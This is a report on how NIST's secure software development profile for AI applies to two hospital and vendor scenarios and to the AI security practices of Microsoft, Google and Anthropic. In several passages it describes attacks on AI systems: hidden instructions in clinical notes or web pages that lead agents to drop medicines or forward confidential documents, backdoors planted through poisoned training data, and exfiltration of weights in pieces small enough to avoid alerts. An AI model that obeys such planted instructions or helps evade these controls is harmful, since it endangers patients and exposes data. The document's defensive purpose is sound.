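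Under PS.1.3, developers monitor the confidentiality of weights only for closed models. Alder Valley's project description calls the model "open-weight", so someone reading it quickly could turn off confidentiality monitoring for everything. The profile entry therefore lists the base model and the adapter as separate files. The base model gets a cryptographic hash, while the adapter gets a hash, encryption and monitoring for unauthorised reading.

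Neither developer air-gaps its working model, since doctors and customers have to reach it over a network. This is consistent with PS.1.3.R4, which lists air-gapping as only one of its examples. Corvane keeps its archive of older models offline and records why it can't do the same for the current one.

**Models trained on sensitive data.** PS.3.2.R2 recommends that developers decide whether to limit a model to people who already have access to the sensitive data it was trained on. If Alder Valley applied that limit, no doctor could use the model, because none has access to all 400,000 notes. The recommendation leaves the decision to developers, so Alder Valley sets separate rules for handling the weights and sending prompts. Only engineers with clearance for the whole training set may handle the weights. Doctors may use the model as long as it does not reveal other patients' details. To check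 this before each release, the engineers give the model the opening words of 2,000 training notes and see whether it completes them. They also leave psychiatric notes out of training, because a test of 2,000 notes can miss a leak and leaked psychiatric notes would do the most harm.

Corvane cannot apply this restriction to its main model, which it trained on publicly available web text. When it fine-tunes a version on a customer's own data, it applies the restriction by giving only that customer's accounts access.

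**Monitoring.** The hospitals' security team already watches every server in the group around the clock, so Alder Valley uses their monitoring as a common control instead of having its four engineers take turns. Alder Valley only has to set the risk threshold for alerts. The team usually sets an alert for when a server sends more than 1 gigabyte to an unfamiliar address. That would detect theft of the base model, which anyone can download, but not of the smaller adapter. Alder Valley therefore lowers the threshold for this server to 20 megabytes. This causes few false alarms because each summary is only a few kilobytes of text, but a thief could still avoid an alert by sending the adapter out in small pieces.

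Corvane's own team has a harder job because its researchers move terabytes between servers every day. The team forces all traffic that leaves the cluster through a few monitored gateways and sets its thresholds there.

**Training data.** An outsider trying to poison Alder Valley's notes would first have to break into the record system, where they could do more harm than by influencing a summary. The engineers therefore spend most of their effort under PW.3.1 on ordinary faults. They look for notes filed under the wrong patient and paragraphs that doctors copy from one note to the next, and they check whether one hospital supplies most of the text. Two doctors read a sample of 500 notes. Corvane runs automated checks on all its data, and people read a share of the fine-tuning examples.

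Alder Valley can easily trace the notes under PW.3.2 because it keeps a locked list linking each one to its original record. It knows nothing about the data used to build the base model, because the producer has not published that information, so it documents the gap. Corvane goes further and bars data of unknown provenance from fine-tuning.

**Acquired components.** Under PW.4.4.R1, Booth and colleagues list acquired models, datasets, reward models, adaptation layers and configuration parameters. Corvane downloads few models, but it buys thousands of examples from contractors, any of whom might insert something malicious or paste in the output of another company's model. It pays other contractors to recheck one example in twenty. This is the most important of the eight items for Alder Valley, because its whole product is built on a file someone else made.

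### Putting numbers on an omission

Alder Valley omits PW.3.3, the task on adversarial samples. For its model, such a sample would be a clinical note containing a hidden instruction, for example to leave an allergy out of the summary. Producing enough of these samples, training on them and testing the result would cost about $60,000 a year in engineers' time and outside help.

To decide whether this is worth paying, the group estimates how much loss the measure would prevent in an average year:

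yearly benefit = yearly probability of a harmful attack × loss if it happens × expected reduction

It estimates a 2% probability and a loss of $1.5 million, mostly for the investigation and legal claims, and thinks that adversarial samples would reduce the expected loss by 40%. The benefit is 0.02 × $1,500,000 × 0.4 = $12,000 a year, a fifth of the cost, so the calculation favours leaving them out.

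The 2% is a guess, so the group varies it. It also repeats the calculation with a loss of $15 million, to cover an attack that seriously injures patients.

| Yearly probability | Benefit if the loss is $1.5 million | Benefit if the loss is $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 2% | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| 5% | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| 20% | $120,000 | $1,200,000 |

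The measure is worth its cost if the probability is above 10% with the smaller loss, or above 1% with the larger one. Alder Valley estimates the probability at 2%, so using the larger loss reverses the decision.

Alder Valley will not be able to tell from experience which row is right. Even if the true probability of an attack were 45% a year, the model would have about a one in twenty chance of running for five years without one, since 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05. To rule out a probability of 10% with the same confidence, Alder Valley would need 29 years without an attack. It could pool its experience with other hospitals, but attackers' methods change from year to year, so old data are little help in predicting next year's risk. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the true probability and the true loss are both three times the estimate, the benefit is nine times as high, or $108,000.

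An average also describes a rare disaster poorly. A 2% annual chance of losing $1.5 million averages $30,000 a year, but the loss would be zero in about 49 years out of 50 and $1.5 million in the other. A hospital group can survive that loss, but Corvane might not survive the theft of its weights, and a thief might use them to harm people whose losses wouldn't appear in Corvane's accounts. The probability also depends on which defences Corvane keeps, because attackers may look for companies that have dropped one. For PS.1.3, Corvane therefore skips this calculation. It decides which attackers it wants to be able to stop, then tests whether its measures would stop them.

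The calculation is still useful to Alder Valley, because a colleague who objects to the omission has to argue for a probability above 10% or a much larger loss. But the main reason for the omission has to be how the system works. Only logged-in staff can write the notes that the model reads, and the model can't send messages or change records. Even this reason has a weak point, because doctors sometimes paste a patient's email into a note.

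### The record of the decision

Alder Valley writes the omission down as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | PW.3.3: include adversarial samples in training and testing data |
| System | Discharge summary model, release 1.2 |
| Decision | Omit, for both training and testing |
| Reason | Only logged-in staff write the notes. The model has no access to email or to the record system. Estimated benefit $12,000 a year, cost $60,000; with a loss of $1.5 million the decision flips at a yearly probability of 10%, with $15 million at 1%. The legal department found no duty that requires this measure. |
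| Compensating measure | A doctor compares every summary with the notes before signing it. |
| Residual risk | Hidden text in a note, from a stolen account or a pasted email, makes the model leave out or invent a medicine, and the doctor misses it. Unlikely, but possibly severe. |
| Approver | Chief medical officer and head of information security, 12 October 2026 |
| Evidence | Server access settings, log of doctors' signatures, monthly audit of 100 summaries, spreadsheet with the calculation |
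| Review trigger | The model starts to read letters from outside, gains access to other systems, or moves to a new base model; another hospital reports an attack of this kind |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027. After that the task applies unless the approvers renew the omission. |

The group calls this an omission, even though the doctor's check is a compensating measure. The check may catch a bad summary, but it does not make the model harder to fool, so it falls short of the comparable protection that NIST expects from a substitute. The people who approve the omission are those who would have to answer for an injured patient. An engineer who would otherwise have to do the work should not be the one to approve skipping it.

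Alder Valley based this form on the justification for waived requirements that NIST calls for in PW.1. The examples for PW.1.2 in the draft of SSDF version 1.2 (Booth et al.) also include adding the team's mitigations to the software's security requirements. This step is easy to overlook. Once the doctor's signature is a security requirement, a manager who later wants to save time by sending summaries out automatically has to reopen the decision on PW.3.3.

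SP 800-218A adds a duty to document the parts of a model that secure practices do not cover. For Alder Valley, the largest such part is the base model's training data. The group records this gap separately, even though it omitted nothing, because it marked PW.3.2 "keep" and a reader who saw only that word would assume there was no gap.

Under NIST's stricter rule in SP 800-53B, organisations account for every control in the baseline they selected, including those they kept. They should be able to defend their decisions with mission needs and explicit judgements about risk, and responsible officials approve the reasons when they approve the system's security and privacy plans. Following this rule, Alder Valley gives each of the profile's 48 tasks a row, though most rows need only a line. Where its decisions differ within a task, it records them item by item. Corvane does the same for PS.1.1,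 keeping the recommendation on storage but adapting the consideration on human access.

*Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026) identifies the essential elements of security, privacy and supply chain risk management plans. The guide is Revision 2 of SP 800-18, published in June 2026, and replaces a version from 2006. US federal agencies have to keep such plans, and other organisations may use the guide voluntarily. A hospital group that fine-tunes a third party's model on patient data needs all three plans, and it can combine them.

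*Developing Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Plans for Systems*, NIST's June 2025 draft, has two features that suit a developer's profile well. The first is that it keeps a review log, which records who examined the plan, when, and what they said, separate from a change record, which records what changed and who changed it. With both, an auditor can tell whether someone reviewed a decision and kept it or nobody has looked at it since. The second is that it gives each system a permanent identifier. The identifier alone is not enough for a model, because every round of fine-tuning produces new weights, and a decision about release 1.2 may be wrong for release 1.3.

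NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, the announcement of the final guide, encourages machine-readable plans that software can update, and offers example outlines for organisations that still work with documents. Alder Valley fills in an outline, while Corvane stores each decision as structured data beside its code so an automatic check can block a release if an exception has expired.

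Corvane already has a similar document because its business customers expect certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The standard requires a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the organisation considers necessary, why it included them, and whether it has implemented them. The organisation must also justify leaving out any control in the standard's annex. Since an organisation may add controls from other sources, Corvane enters the SP 800-218A tasks as extra rows, so the outside auditor who checks the statement also sees them. Having to justify inclusions is also useful because money spent on a measure nobody can explain may be better spent on another.

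NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, a general framework for managing cybersecurity risk, uses organisational profiles that can describe a current state, a target state or both. The record lacks this distinction, so "keep" may mean that a developer already does something or that it intends to. Corvane keeps PO.5.3, for example, but so far monitors only two of its three clusters. The developers can borrow the form of a CSF profile but not its rows. Booth and colleagues note in the SSDF draft that SSDF practices may support the CSF but do not map to it, and that different people are usually responsible for the two.

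### Dividing the work with a supplier

Alder Valley considered fine-tuning Corvane's model through Corvane's service before it chose an open-weight model. The profile suggests an agreement in such cases, which for the items above might have looked like this.

| Item | Alder Valley | Corvane | What Corvane provides as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS.1.3 | Never holds the weights | Protects the base and fine-tuned weights | Yearly report from an outside auditor |
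| PS.3.2.R2 | Decides which staff may use the model | Blocks all other accounts | Monthly access log |
| PO.5.3 | Watches how its own staff use the model | Monitors the servers and reports incidents within 24 hours | Incident reports and a yearly drill |
| PW.3.1 and PW.3.2 | Checks and traces the notes | Checks and traces all other data | Signed statement with a summary of sources |
| PW.3.3 | Describes how someone might misuse a clinical note | Produces the samples, trains on them and tests the result | Test results for each version |
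| PW.4.4 | Tests each version on old cases | Announces new versions 60 days ahead | Version number with every answer |

Under this arrangement, Alder Valley would have had adversarial samples without paying $60,000 for them, because Corvane makes them for all its customers. But patients' notes would have left the hospitals. HIPAA would then have required a further contract on how Corvane handles the notes, and Alder Valley would still have had to answer to its patients for a breach on Corvane's servers.

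The table also leaves open who deletes the notes after training, which could cause trouble later. The profile suggests that developers consider storing training data for future reference, but a hospital will usually want its supplier to delete the notes, so the two parties have to settle this in the contract. Corvane can promise to report an incident within 24 hours only if its cloud provider promises to tell Corvane sooner than that.

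With the open-weight model there is nobody to sign such a table. The producer published the weights under a licence that excludes all warranties, and it does not answer questions about its training data. Booth and colleagues foresee something like this in the SSDF draft. Their examples under PO.1.3 include a process for handling the risk when third-party components do not meet the buyer's requirements, with periodic reviews of each exception. A hospital without a contract can still do a good deal on its own:

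- It can choose a producer that does more than it has to. Alder Valley compared four models and dropped two whose producers gave no address for reporting security flaws.
- It can fix the version. The engineers downloaded the files once, compared them with the hashes on the producer's official page, and stored them in an internal repository, the only place from which servers may load a model.
- It can inspect the files before they come near patient data. Alder Valley accepts only formats that store numbers without executable instructions, and it first loads a new model on an isolated machine.
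- It can test the model for the job in hand. The engineers compare its drafts with the doctors' own letters for 300 old cases. This will reveal a model that is bad at summaries, but probably not a backdoor with a trigger that none of the cases contains.
- It can limit what a bad model could do. The server has no route to the internet and no permission to write to the record system, so a hidden backdoor could spoil a summary but would have great difficulty sending patient data to anyone.

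These measures need repeating. The draft's examples under PW.4.1 include reviewing a component again if an organisation starts to use it in a substantially different way. If Alder Valley wanted the same model to sort emergency patients by urgency, its tests on discharge letters would be little evidence of how well the model would do so. The examples under PW.4.4 include checking for newly published vulnerabilities and changes of ownership, and checking whether anyone still maintains the component. For a file of weights, maintenance mostly means that the producer would publish a corrected model if someone found a serious flaw. Alder Valley assumes the producer would not, so it keeps a second open-weight model from another producer, already fine-tuned and tested, which it could switch to within a day.

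The medical product is still built around a model whose training history is unknown. The group lists the model as a critical component in its supply chain plan and writes a record like the one for PW.3.3, which the same two approvers must sign. If they refuse, the doctors go back to writing the summaries themselves.

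## Microsoft and Google: extending an in-house development process to AI models

Alder Valley and Corvane started from NIST's list and made a decision about each item. Microsoft and Google already had secure development processes before NIST wrote the SSDF, and both have extended those processes to AI. Neither appears to have published a profile that goes through the SSDF task by task for its AI models. Outsiders have to work out what the two companies changed by reading blog posts, white papers and compliance pages, many of which also advise customers or promote products.

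### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft introduced its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) in 2004, when Windows had serious security problems. The current version of the SDL has 10 practices and 49 requirements, according to OWASP SAMM, a project that publishes a model for assessing software security programmes.

All Microsoft development teams must follow the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), according to the company's undated description of it. The process has five phases (requirements, design, implementation, verification and release), each with mandatory checks and approvals. During design, the team writes a threat model, a structured analysis of who or what could harm the product and how. During verification, someone other than the author reviews the code, and automated tools look for security flaws, exposed passwords and vulnerable open-source components. A finished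 build goes first to the team that made it, then to all Microsoft employees, then to customers who chose early releases, and finally to everyone. Microsoft also says, on a compliance page that lists audits up to November 2025, that new features and material changes need a final security and privacy review before release.

*Appendix R*, from an older version of Microsoft's SDL for agile teams, lists some of the rules individually, labels each as a requirement or a recommendation, and shows which kinds of product it covers. One requirement was not to build products with Visual Basic 6. Microsoft does not seem to have published anything as exact for AI.

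### What Microsoft added for AI

On 3 February 2026, in *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*, Microsoft (2026) announced "SDL for AI" and named six areas that it covers:

- threat modelling for AI
- observability, meaning records detailed enough to show what an AI system did and why
- protection of AI memory, the information a system keeps between steps or conversations
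- identities and role-based permissions for agents, which are AI programs that take actions such as sending email
- model publishing, the process for releasing and managing models
- shutdown mechanisms that stop a system safely when something goes wrong

Microsoft gave each area one line and promised practical guidance in the following months. It has since published longer posts on threat modelling, observability and memory, the last of them on 22 June 2026, but it does not seem to have done the same for the other three areas.

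Training data and weights are not on the list, but Microsoft says elsewhere in the announcement that they need protection equivalent to that of source code. This is effectively the wider reading of PS.1.1 that NIST adopted in its profile. Microsoft's example is a login system that recognises faces. An attacker poisons its training data so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, and anyone with that picture can then log in. Microsoft may cover this risk under model publishing or under older rules for source code, but it doesn't specify which in the announcement.

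Microsoft's post on threat modelling recommends ranking risks by severity alone and using likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may need human review, while frequent ones need automated controls. Risk managers often multiply an event's harm by its likelihood, as Alder Valley did for adversarial samples. Microsoft argues that this doesn't work for a service with a huge number of users, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day.

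Multiplying likelihood by severity understates the risk when a team uses the probability for a single interaction. If a service handles 3 billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 3,000 times a day, and multiplying the harm by 3,000 gives a suitably large number. Microsoft argues more convincingly that teams under pressure use low likelihood as an excuse to dismiss severe risks, and that ranking by severity makes this harder. However, a small team that ranks risks this way could spend most of its year on severe but very remote scenarios.

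In the post, Microsoft also treats some residual risk as normal for AI, because the same input can produce different outputs. It therefore advises teams to limit the damage a failure can do, for example by giving an agent few permissions and requiring human approval for irreversible actions. But if a team cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm to people, Microsoft says the team should rethink the feature.

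In its spring 2026 post on observability, Microsoft describes an attack that ordinary monitoring would miss because no program crashes and no error rate rises. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up, and the research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions. The research agent passes the text to the email agent, which obeys the instructions and forwards confidential documents to an outsider. To reconstruct the attack, a team needs a log of the prompts and answers, the source of each retrieved text, the tools each agent used and the permissions it had. The team also needs one identifier for the whole conversation, since an attack can build up over many harmless-looking messages. These logs can contain a lot of private information, so Microsoft recommends explicit rules for what to keep and who may read it.

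### Mandatory items and exceptions

Microsoft did not specify in its February announcement whether all six areas are mandatory, although every Microsoft team must follow the SDL. It describes SDL for AI as a way of working that "goes far beyond a checklist", and wants teams to be able to adapt the guidance to their own product as long as they preserve the necessary security properties, which it does not list.

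The post on observability comes closest to a firm rule. In it, Microsoft advises other companies to make observability standards "codified requirements" and to make observability a condition of release. Microsoft says only that it has built better AI observability into its own development practices, so a customer cannot tell whether a Microsoft team could release an agent without it.

Microsoft is more specific about exceptions in general. The undated guide Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* suggests the SSDF as one starting point for an organisation's standards and sets out what should happen when a team cannot meet one of them in time:

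1. The team documents why it needs an exception, what it can do in the short term to reduce the risk, how it will eventually comply, and when the exception expires.
2. The severity of the risk determines which level of management reviews the request.
3. Those managers approve or refuse it.
4. The organisation tracks the exception until the team has fixed the problem, and reviews it again if the risk changes.
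5. If the exception expires first, the team has to apply again.

This resembles Alder Valley's record for PW.3.3, but Alder Valley had no plan to start using adversarial samples. Microsoft's procedure is for teams that will comply later, so it suits a late security fix better than a task that a company has decided it doesn't need. The company would have to remove that task from the standard itself.

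Time-limited exceptions are useful when a company extends its process to AI. Microsoft points out that raising a standard can itself cause non-compliance, because teams need time to catch up. If a company made six new areas mandatory at once, many of its AI products would probably break the rules immediately. Exceptions let it introduce the rules without halting every release, though a team could renew its exception for years. In its guide, which is advice to other organisations, Microsoft does not disclose who approves exceptions for its own AI models, how many are open or how long they last.

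### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 and describes it as a public version of the internal framework it uses to secure its own AI. The first of SAIF's six elements is to extend existing security foundations to AI. The others cover detecting threats, automating defences, keeping controls consistent across platforms, adapting controls quickly, and considering the business process around each AI system.

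SAIF is organised by risk, unlike the SSDF, which is organised by development practice. Google (2025) divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and lists 15 risks, such as reverse-engineering of the model, with the controls that address them. Google says SAIF can help an organisation meet the SSDF, but to show this the organisation still has to connect the controls to SSDF tasks.

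SAIF was fairly abstract at first. In *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Curry and Chuvakin (2025) report that customers asked for more detail about putting it into practice. Google responded in December 2025 with a technical paper on implementing SAIF on its own cloud platform. The paper is less useful to companies that train their models elsewhere.

*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, an undated Google white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande that cites work from 2025, describes how existing security teams take on AI. Google's red team, vulnerability scanners and incident responders keep their roles but have new things to protect. For example, companies often write their own tools for filtering and labelling training data, and these tools tend to have weak security. The paper recommends that all three teams include these tools in their work and that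 organisations record how far they trust each dataset. Grzelak and colleagues expect each organisation to tailor its programme to its business needs and risk tolerance.

### From program builds to model training

Google's most concrete extension comes from its software supply chain, the steps and suppliers through which code becomes a finished program. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) explain how Google applies its existing controls to models.

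The oldest of these is Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg runs programs on Google's production servers, and Binary Authorization controls which programs it may run. Google designed it to prevent one dishonest employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, from acting alone to change production code. Several people must have approved the code, an approved and hardened system must have built the program, and a tamper-evident record must identify the source code. In 2021 Google published a version for other organisations, called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), and later gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

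Chaudhuri and colleagues apply this to AI by treating training as a build. The training framework, the code that defines the model and the datasets are the inputs, and the model is the finished package. Google can then check the same two things about a model as about a program. Model signing shows whether anyone has changed the model since it was made, and build provenance shows what went into it.

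### How model signing works

Hugging Face already let developers sign their models, but few did. Chaudhuri and colleagues think this was because developers had to look after their own cryptographic keys, which is tedious and easy to get wrong. In April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced, an OpenSSF group led by staff of Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a tool meant to make signing easier. It works as follows:

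1. **Hash the files.** A large model is usually a folder containing several files of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. The tool computes a hash for each file, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one character.
2. **List the hashes.** The tool writes a manifest, a list of all the files with their hashes.
3. **Sign the list.** One digital signature covers the whole manifest. The tool stores it in a separate file, so it doesn't have to change the model.
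4. **Verify before loading.** The user specifies whose signature to expect. The tool checks that this person or organisation signed the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results. If anything differs, the user should not load the model.

In the format that OpenSSF describes, a single signature covers the whole set of files. This prevents an attacker from combining genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with an old configuration that has a known flaw. If each file were signed separately, all the signatures in such a combination would still be valid.

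Sigstore, the recommended signing service, removes most of the work of managing keys. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties a temporary key to that identity. The key expires soon after signing, so the developer has no long-lived key to protect. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where a company can look for signatures that someone else made in its name.

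Google (2025) recommends checking the signature when someone uploads a model to a sharing site, when a developer chooses it for an application, and when another team uses it as the basis for further training. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that users should check the signature themselves even if the site already has, because an attacker might have broken into the site.

A developer can also sign checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. This protects a long run on shared computers, where an attacker might replace a checkpoint and wait for the run to crash and restart from it. But checkpoints can be enormous and signing them takes time, so in 2024 the tool did not sign them by default. A company that trains for months on a rented cluster has more reason to accept the delay than a team with a short run on its own machines.

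NVIDIA now signs each version of its published models in the OpenSSF format, so the method is in use outside Google.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular person, organisation or program signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. But even a perfectly secure training system can produce a model with a backdoor if the training data is poisoned, and the developer will then sign that model. Google's claim that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model" if the training infrastructure is secure is therefore too strong.

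The signer's identity matters as much as the signature. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a demonstration in which researchers altered a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a name that looked legitimate. The researchers could also have given that model a valid signature, and only a user who knew which identity to expect would have noticed the problem. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a verification command in which the user specifies the expected identity and the service that vouches for it, such as the signer's login provider.

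| What a user wants to know | Signature on the model | Signed provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the files since signing? | Yes, it shows this | Yes, if the record includes the model's hash |
| Which code and datasets went into the model? | No | As far as the training system recorded them |
| Was the training data clean? | No | No, but it shows which data to examine |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | No | No |
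| Is the file safe to open? | No | No |

The last row covers formats such as pickle because a signed pickle file can still run an attacker's code. Signing and safe file formats protect against different attacks, so a company needs both.

### Provenance under SLSA

SLSA grades how much a buyer can trust a record of how a producer built its software. At build level 1, the producer supplies this record. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from others and keeps the signing key away from the people who start builds, so they can't forge the record.

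In April 2024 Google was starting to sign provenance records for its models in the SLSA format. Each record ties a model to the service account (an account for a program rather than a person) that trained it. If an insider later overwrites the weights, the model no longer matches its record.

The higher levels are difficult to reach for models because of how models are trained. An ordinary build follows a script, takes minutes or hours, and can run in a sealed environment where every input is known, whereas training is often a series of improvised steps across several systems. Some training libraries let engineers add data or code to a run that has already started, because restarting would cost too much. An isolated training service would also have to support specialised AI chips, which ordinary build services rarely need.

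Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways of recording what went into a model:

- Training libraries can log each dataset they read and each model they write. This misses anything that engineers read or write by another route.
- The company can search low-level storage logs, which cover every file. But it is hard to work out from millions of entries which files belonged to which model.
- The company can run training in a sandbox that blocks every input not declared in advance. This gives the most reliable record, but every team has to work this way.

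Google was exploring the second method in 2024 because it already had extensive logs of data access. A start-up without such logs would probably do better with the first method, and could add a sandbox for its most important runs.

A developer also has to decide how much detail to record about the data. Recording only a dataset's name and location takes little storage or work, but doesn't reveal whether someone has since edited the contents. With more of both, the developer can include a cryptographic record of every example, which would later let it check whether a particular document was in the training set. Google had not settled on either approach in 2024, and its data provenance did not yet show whether anyone had tampered with a dataset. In 2025 it still described signed datasets and tamper-proof records of evaluation results as future goals.

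Even an incomplete record helps after an attack. Google gives every version of a dataset or model a unique, permanent identifier. If its security team finds that someone poisoned a dataset in March, the team can look up which models used that version and retest or retrain them. Without the record, the team would have to suspect every model trained since March.

### How the measures relate to SSDF tasks

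The mapping below is an interpretation for comparison with NIST's profile and comes from neither company.

| Company | Measure | Closest SSDF task | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Threat modelling for AI | PW.1.1, risk analysis of the design | Close |
| Microsoft | Logs of prompts, answers and tool use | RV.1.1, gathering information about vulnerabilities | Close to the AI profile's advice on logging inputs and outputs |
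| Microsoft | Shutdown mechanisms | RV.2.2, responding to a flaw | Partial: the task also calls for criteria for when to stop using a model |
| Google | Model signing | PS.2.1, letting buyers verify a release | Close; a buyer that checks the signature also does part of PW.4.4 |
| Google | Signed SLSA provenance for models | PS.3.2, provenance records | Close, and the AI profile mentions SLSA here |
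| Google | Catalogue of dataset versions | PW.3.2, provenance of data | Partial: the task also covers documenting data of unknown origin |

Microsoft's rules on agent identity and memory have no obvious place in this table because they mainly concern running systems, which NIST's profile mostly leaves out. Four of Microsoft's six areas (observability, memory, agent identity and shutdown) deal largely with running systems, while NIST's six new tasks all concern data, weights and development environments. A company that adopted only Microsoft's six areas or only NIST's new tasks would therefore miss much of what the other added.

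### Existing tools and hidden omissions

The main advantage of extending an in-house process is that engineers already use it. Google's build service signs ordinary programs and records their provenance by default, and its servers check the records automatically, so thousands of teams comply with little extra work. The low uptake of the older signing method on Hugging Face suggests that many developers skip security measures that require effort from each of them. Microsoft can likewise send AI features through its existing code reviews, release approvals and staged rollouts. A separate AI profile might end up with a separate team, and product engineers could ignore it until just before release.

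But an extended process also keeps the priorities of the original. Google built its supply chain controls to prevent tampering, and they do that best for models too. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave confidentiality, privacy and the quality of a model's behaviour to other papers. A stolen copy of the weights would still have a valid signature, so signing and provenance are not evidence of strong protection against theft, though Google may well have it.

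Customers also can't see what either company considered and left out. With an organisational profile like Alder Valley's, a customer can look up PW.3.2 and see whether the developer kept, changed or omitted it. Microsoft's list of six areas doesn't include training data, and customers can't tell whether Microsoft left it out deliberately, already covers it under an older rule, or has no rule for it.

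Outside audits only partly make up for this. Auditors check SDL controls for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, including the separation of test and production systems and malware scans of new builds. They can confirm that Microsoft follows these controls, but the controls on its public list are general, and none is specific to poisoned data or model weights.

Microsoft and Google could disclose more without revealing much that would help an attacker. Wind River, which makes software for embedded devices, published a standards map for its own development lifecycle that lists SSDF tasks beside the matching parts of other standards (Wind River, 2023). A similar map for AI from Microsoft or Google could show which team or process covers each of the 48 tasks in NIST's profile, and could mark a task as "not applicable" or "under review" without describing the weakness. Until one exists, a large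 customer can send the company the list of tasks and ask for the same information under a confidentiality agreement, but a small customer probably has too little bargaining power to get an answer.

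## Anthropic and OpenAI: security requirements tied to model capability

Alder Valley and Corvane chose their security measures by asking what they had to protect and who might want it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also ask what a model can do. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, someone who stole its weights could do far more harm than someone who stole a model without that ability. NIST's profile has no scale that links a model's abilities to the protection it needs, but each company has written one.

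### The 2023 proposal

In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic called on developers of the most advanced models to adopt the SSDF and SLSA, a scheme Google started for grading build security. Anthropic thought both were "largely translatable" to models because making and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. With both in place, anyone could trace a deployed model back to the company that developed it. Anthropic also wanted NIST to extend the SSDF to model development, which NIST did a year later. It wanted governments to require both frameworks from the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from.

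"Almost identical" was too optimistic, since nobody can review weights line by line or rebuild a large model to check where it came from. But Anthropic also proposed adding two-party control to the two frameworks, for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy an advanced model. Under this control, nobody has permanent access to these systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague, gives a reason, and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic argued that even small AI companies could do this, and in July 2023 it was still introducing the measure itself.

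### A scale of safety levels

Two months later Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company had to apply stricter safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2, the baseline, was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

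ASL-3 has two parts. The deployment standard is meant to stop customers from misusing the model, and the security standard is meant to stop thieves from taking the weights. A thief can run stolen weights on other computers, where none of Anthropic's filters or monitoring apply.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced most of the specific ASL-3 safeguards in its policy with required outcomes, so that it could change its methods as it learned more. The SSDF similarly specifies outcomes and leaves the methods open. Anthropic also published non-binding plans, separate from the policy, for 17 areas of security, including fake model weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder accessed them.

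The SSDF appears only once in the ASL-3 security standard, in a list of existing guidance to follow "where appropriate". In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on putting ASL-3 into practice, Anthropic says that its security programme incorporates standards from the SSDF, but does not specify which practices it kept, changed or left out.

### Attackers and measures under ASL-3

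Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed this level of protection, but it could no longer rule that out because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons. Anthropic reserved the right to go back to ASL-2.

The security standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic tailors it mainly by deciding which attackers the standard covers.

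| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Political hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the skill to develop new kinds of attack |
| Corporate espionage teams | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Employees who have this access or can request it |

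Anthropic then listed six routes an attack might take: employees' devices, the supply chain, physical intrusion, cloud systems, misuse of limited access to gain more, and copying data out. It says it introduced more than 100 new controls, and the table below shows the main ones. The last column is an interpretation, not Anthropic's own mapping.

| Measure | How it works | Closest task in NIST's profile |
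|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | The network restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights | PS.1.3, protecting weights |
| Two-party control | An employee uses a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a colleague's approval; access then expires | PS.1.3, where multi-party authorisation is an example |
| Approved software only | Company devices refuse to run programs that are not on a list | PO.5.2, securing developers' machines |
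| Stricter code changes | Sensitive code needs extra reviews, signed changes and a responsible team | PS.1.1, protecting code |
| Signed builds | The build system verifies signatures, using SLSA | PS.3.2, provenance |

Anthropic considers the first measure the most experimental. It works because model weights are large. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy out 2 terabytes, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit gives little protection to small files. A 100-megabyte adapter like Alder Valley's could be copied out in under two minutes, and a page describing a secret training method almost instantly. In May 2025 the limits were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to tighten them until undetected theft became very difficult.

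Anthropic sets its own priority for the third measure. It puts employees' devices first in its list of attack routes, although NIST rates PO.5.2 only Medium.

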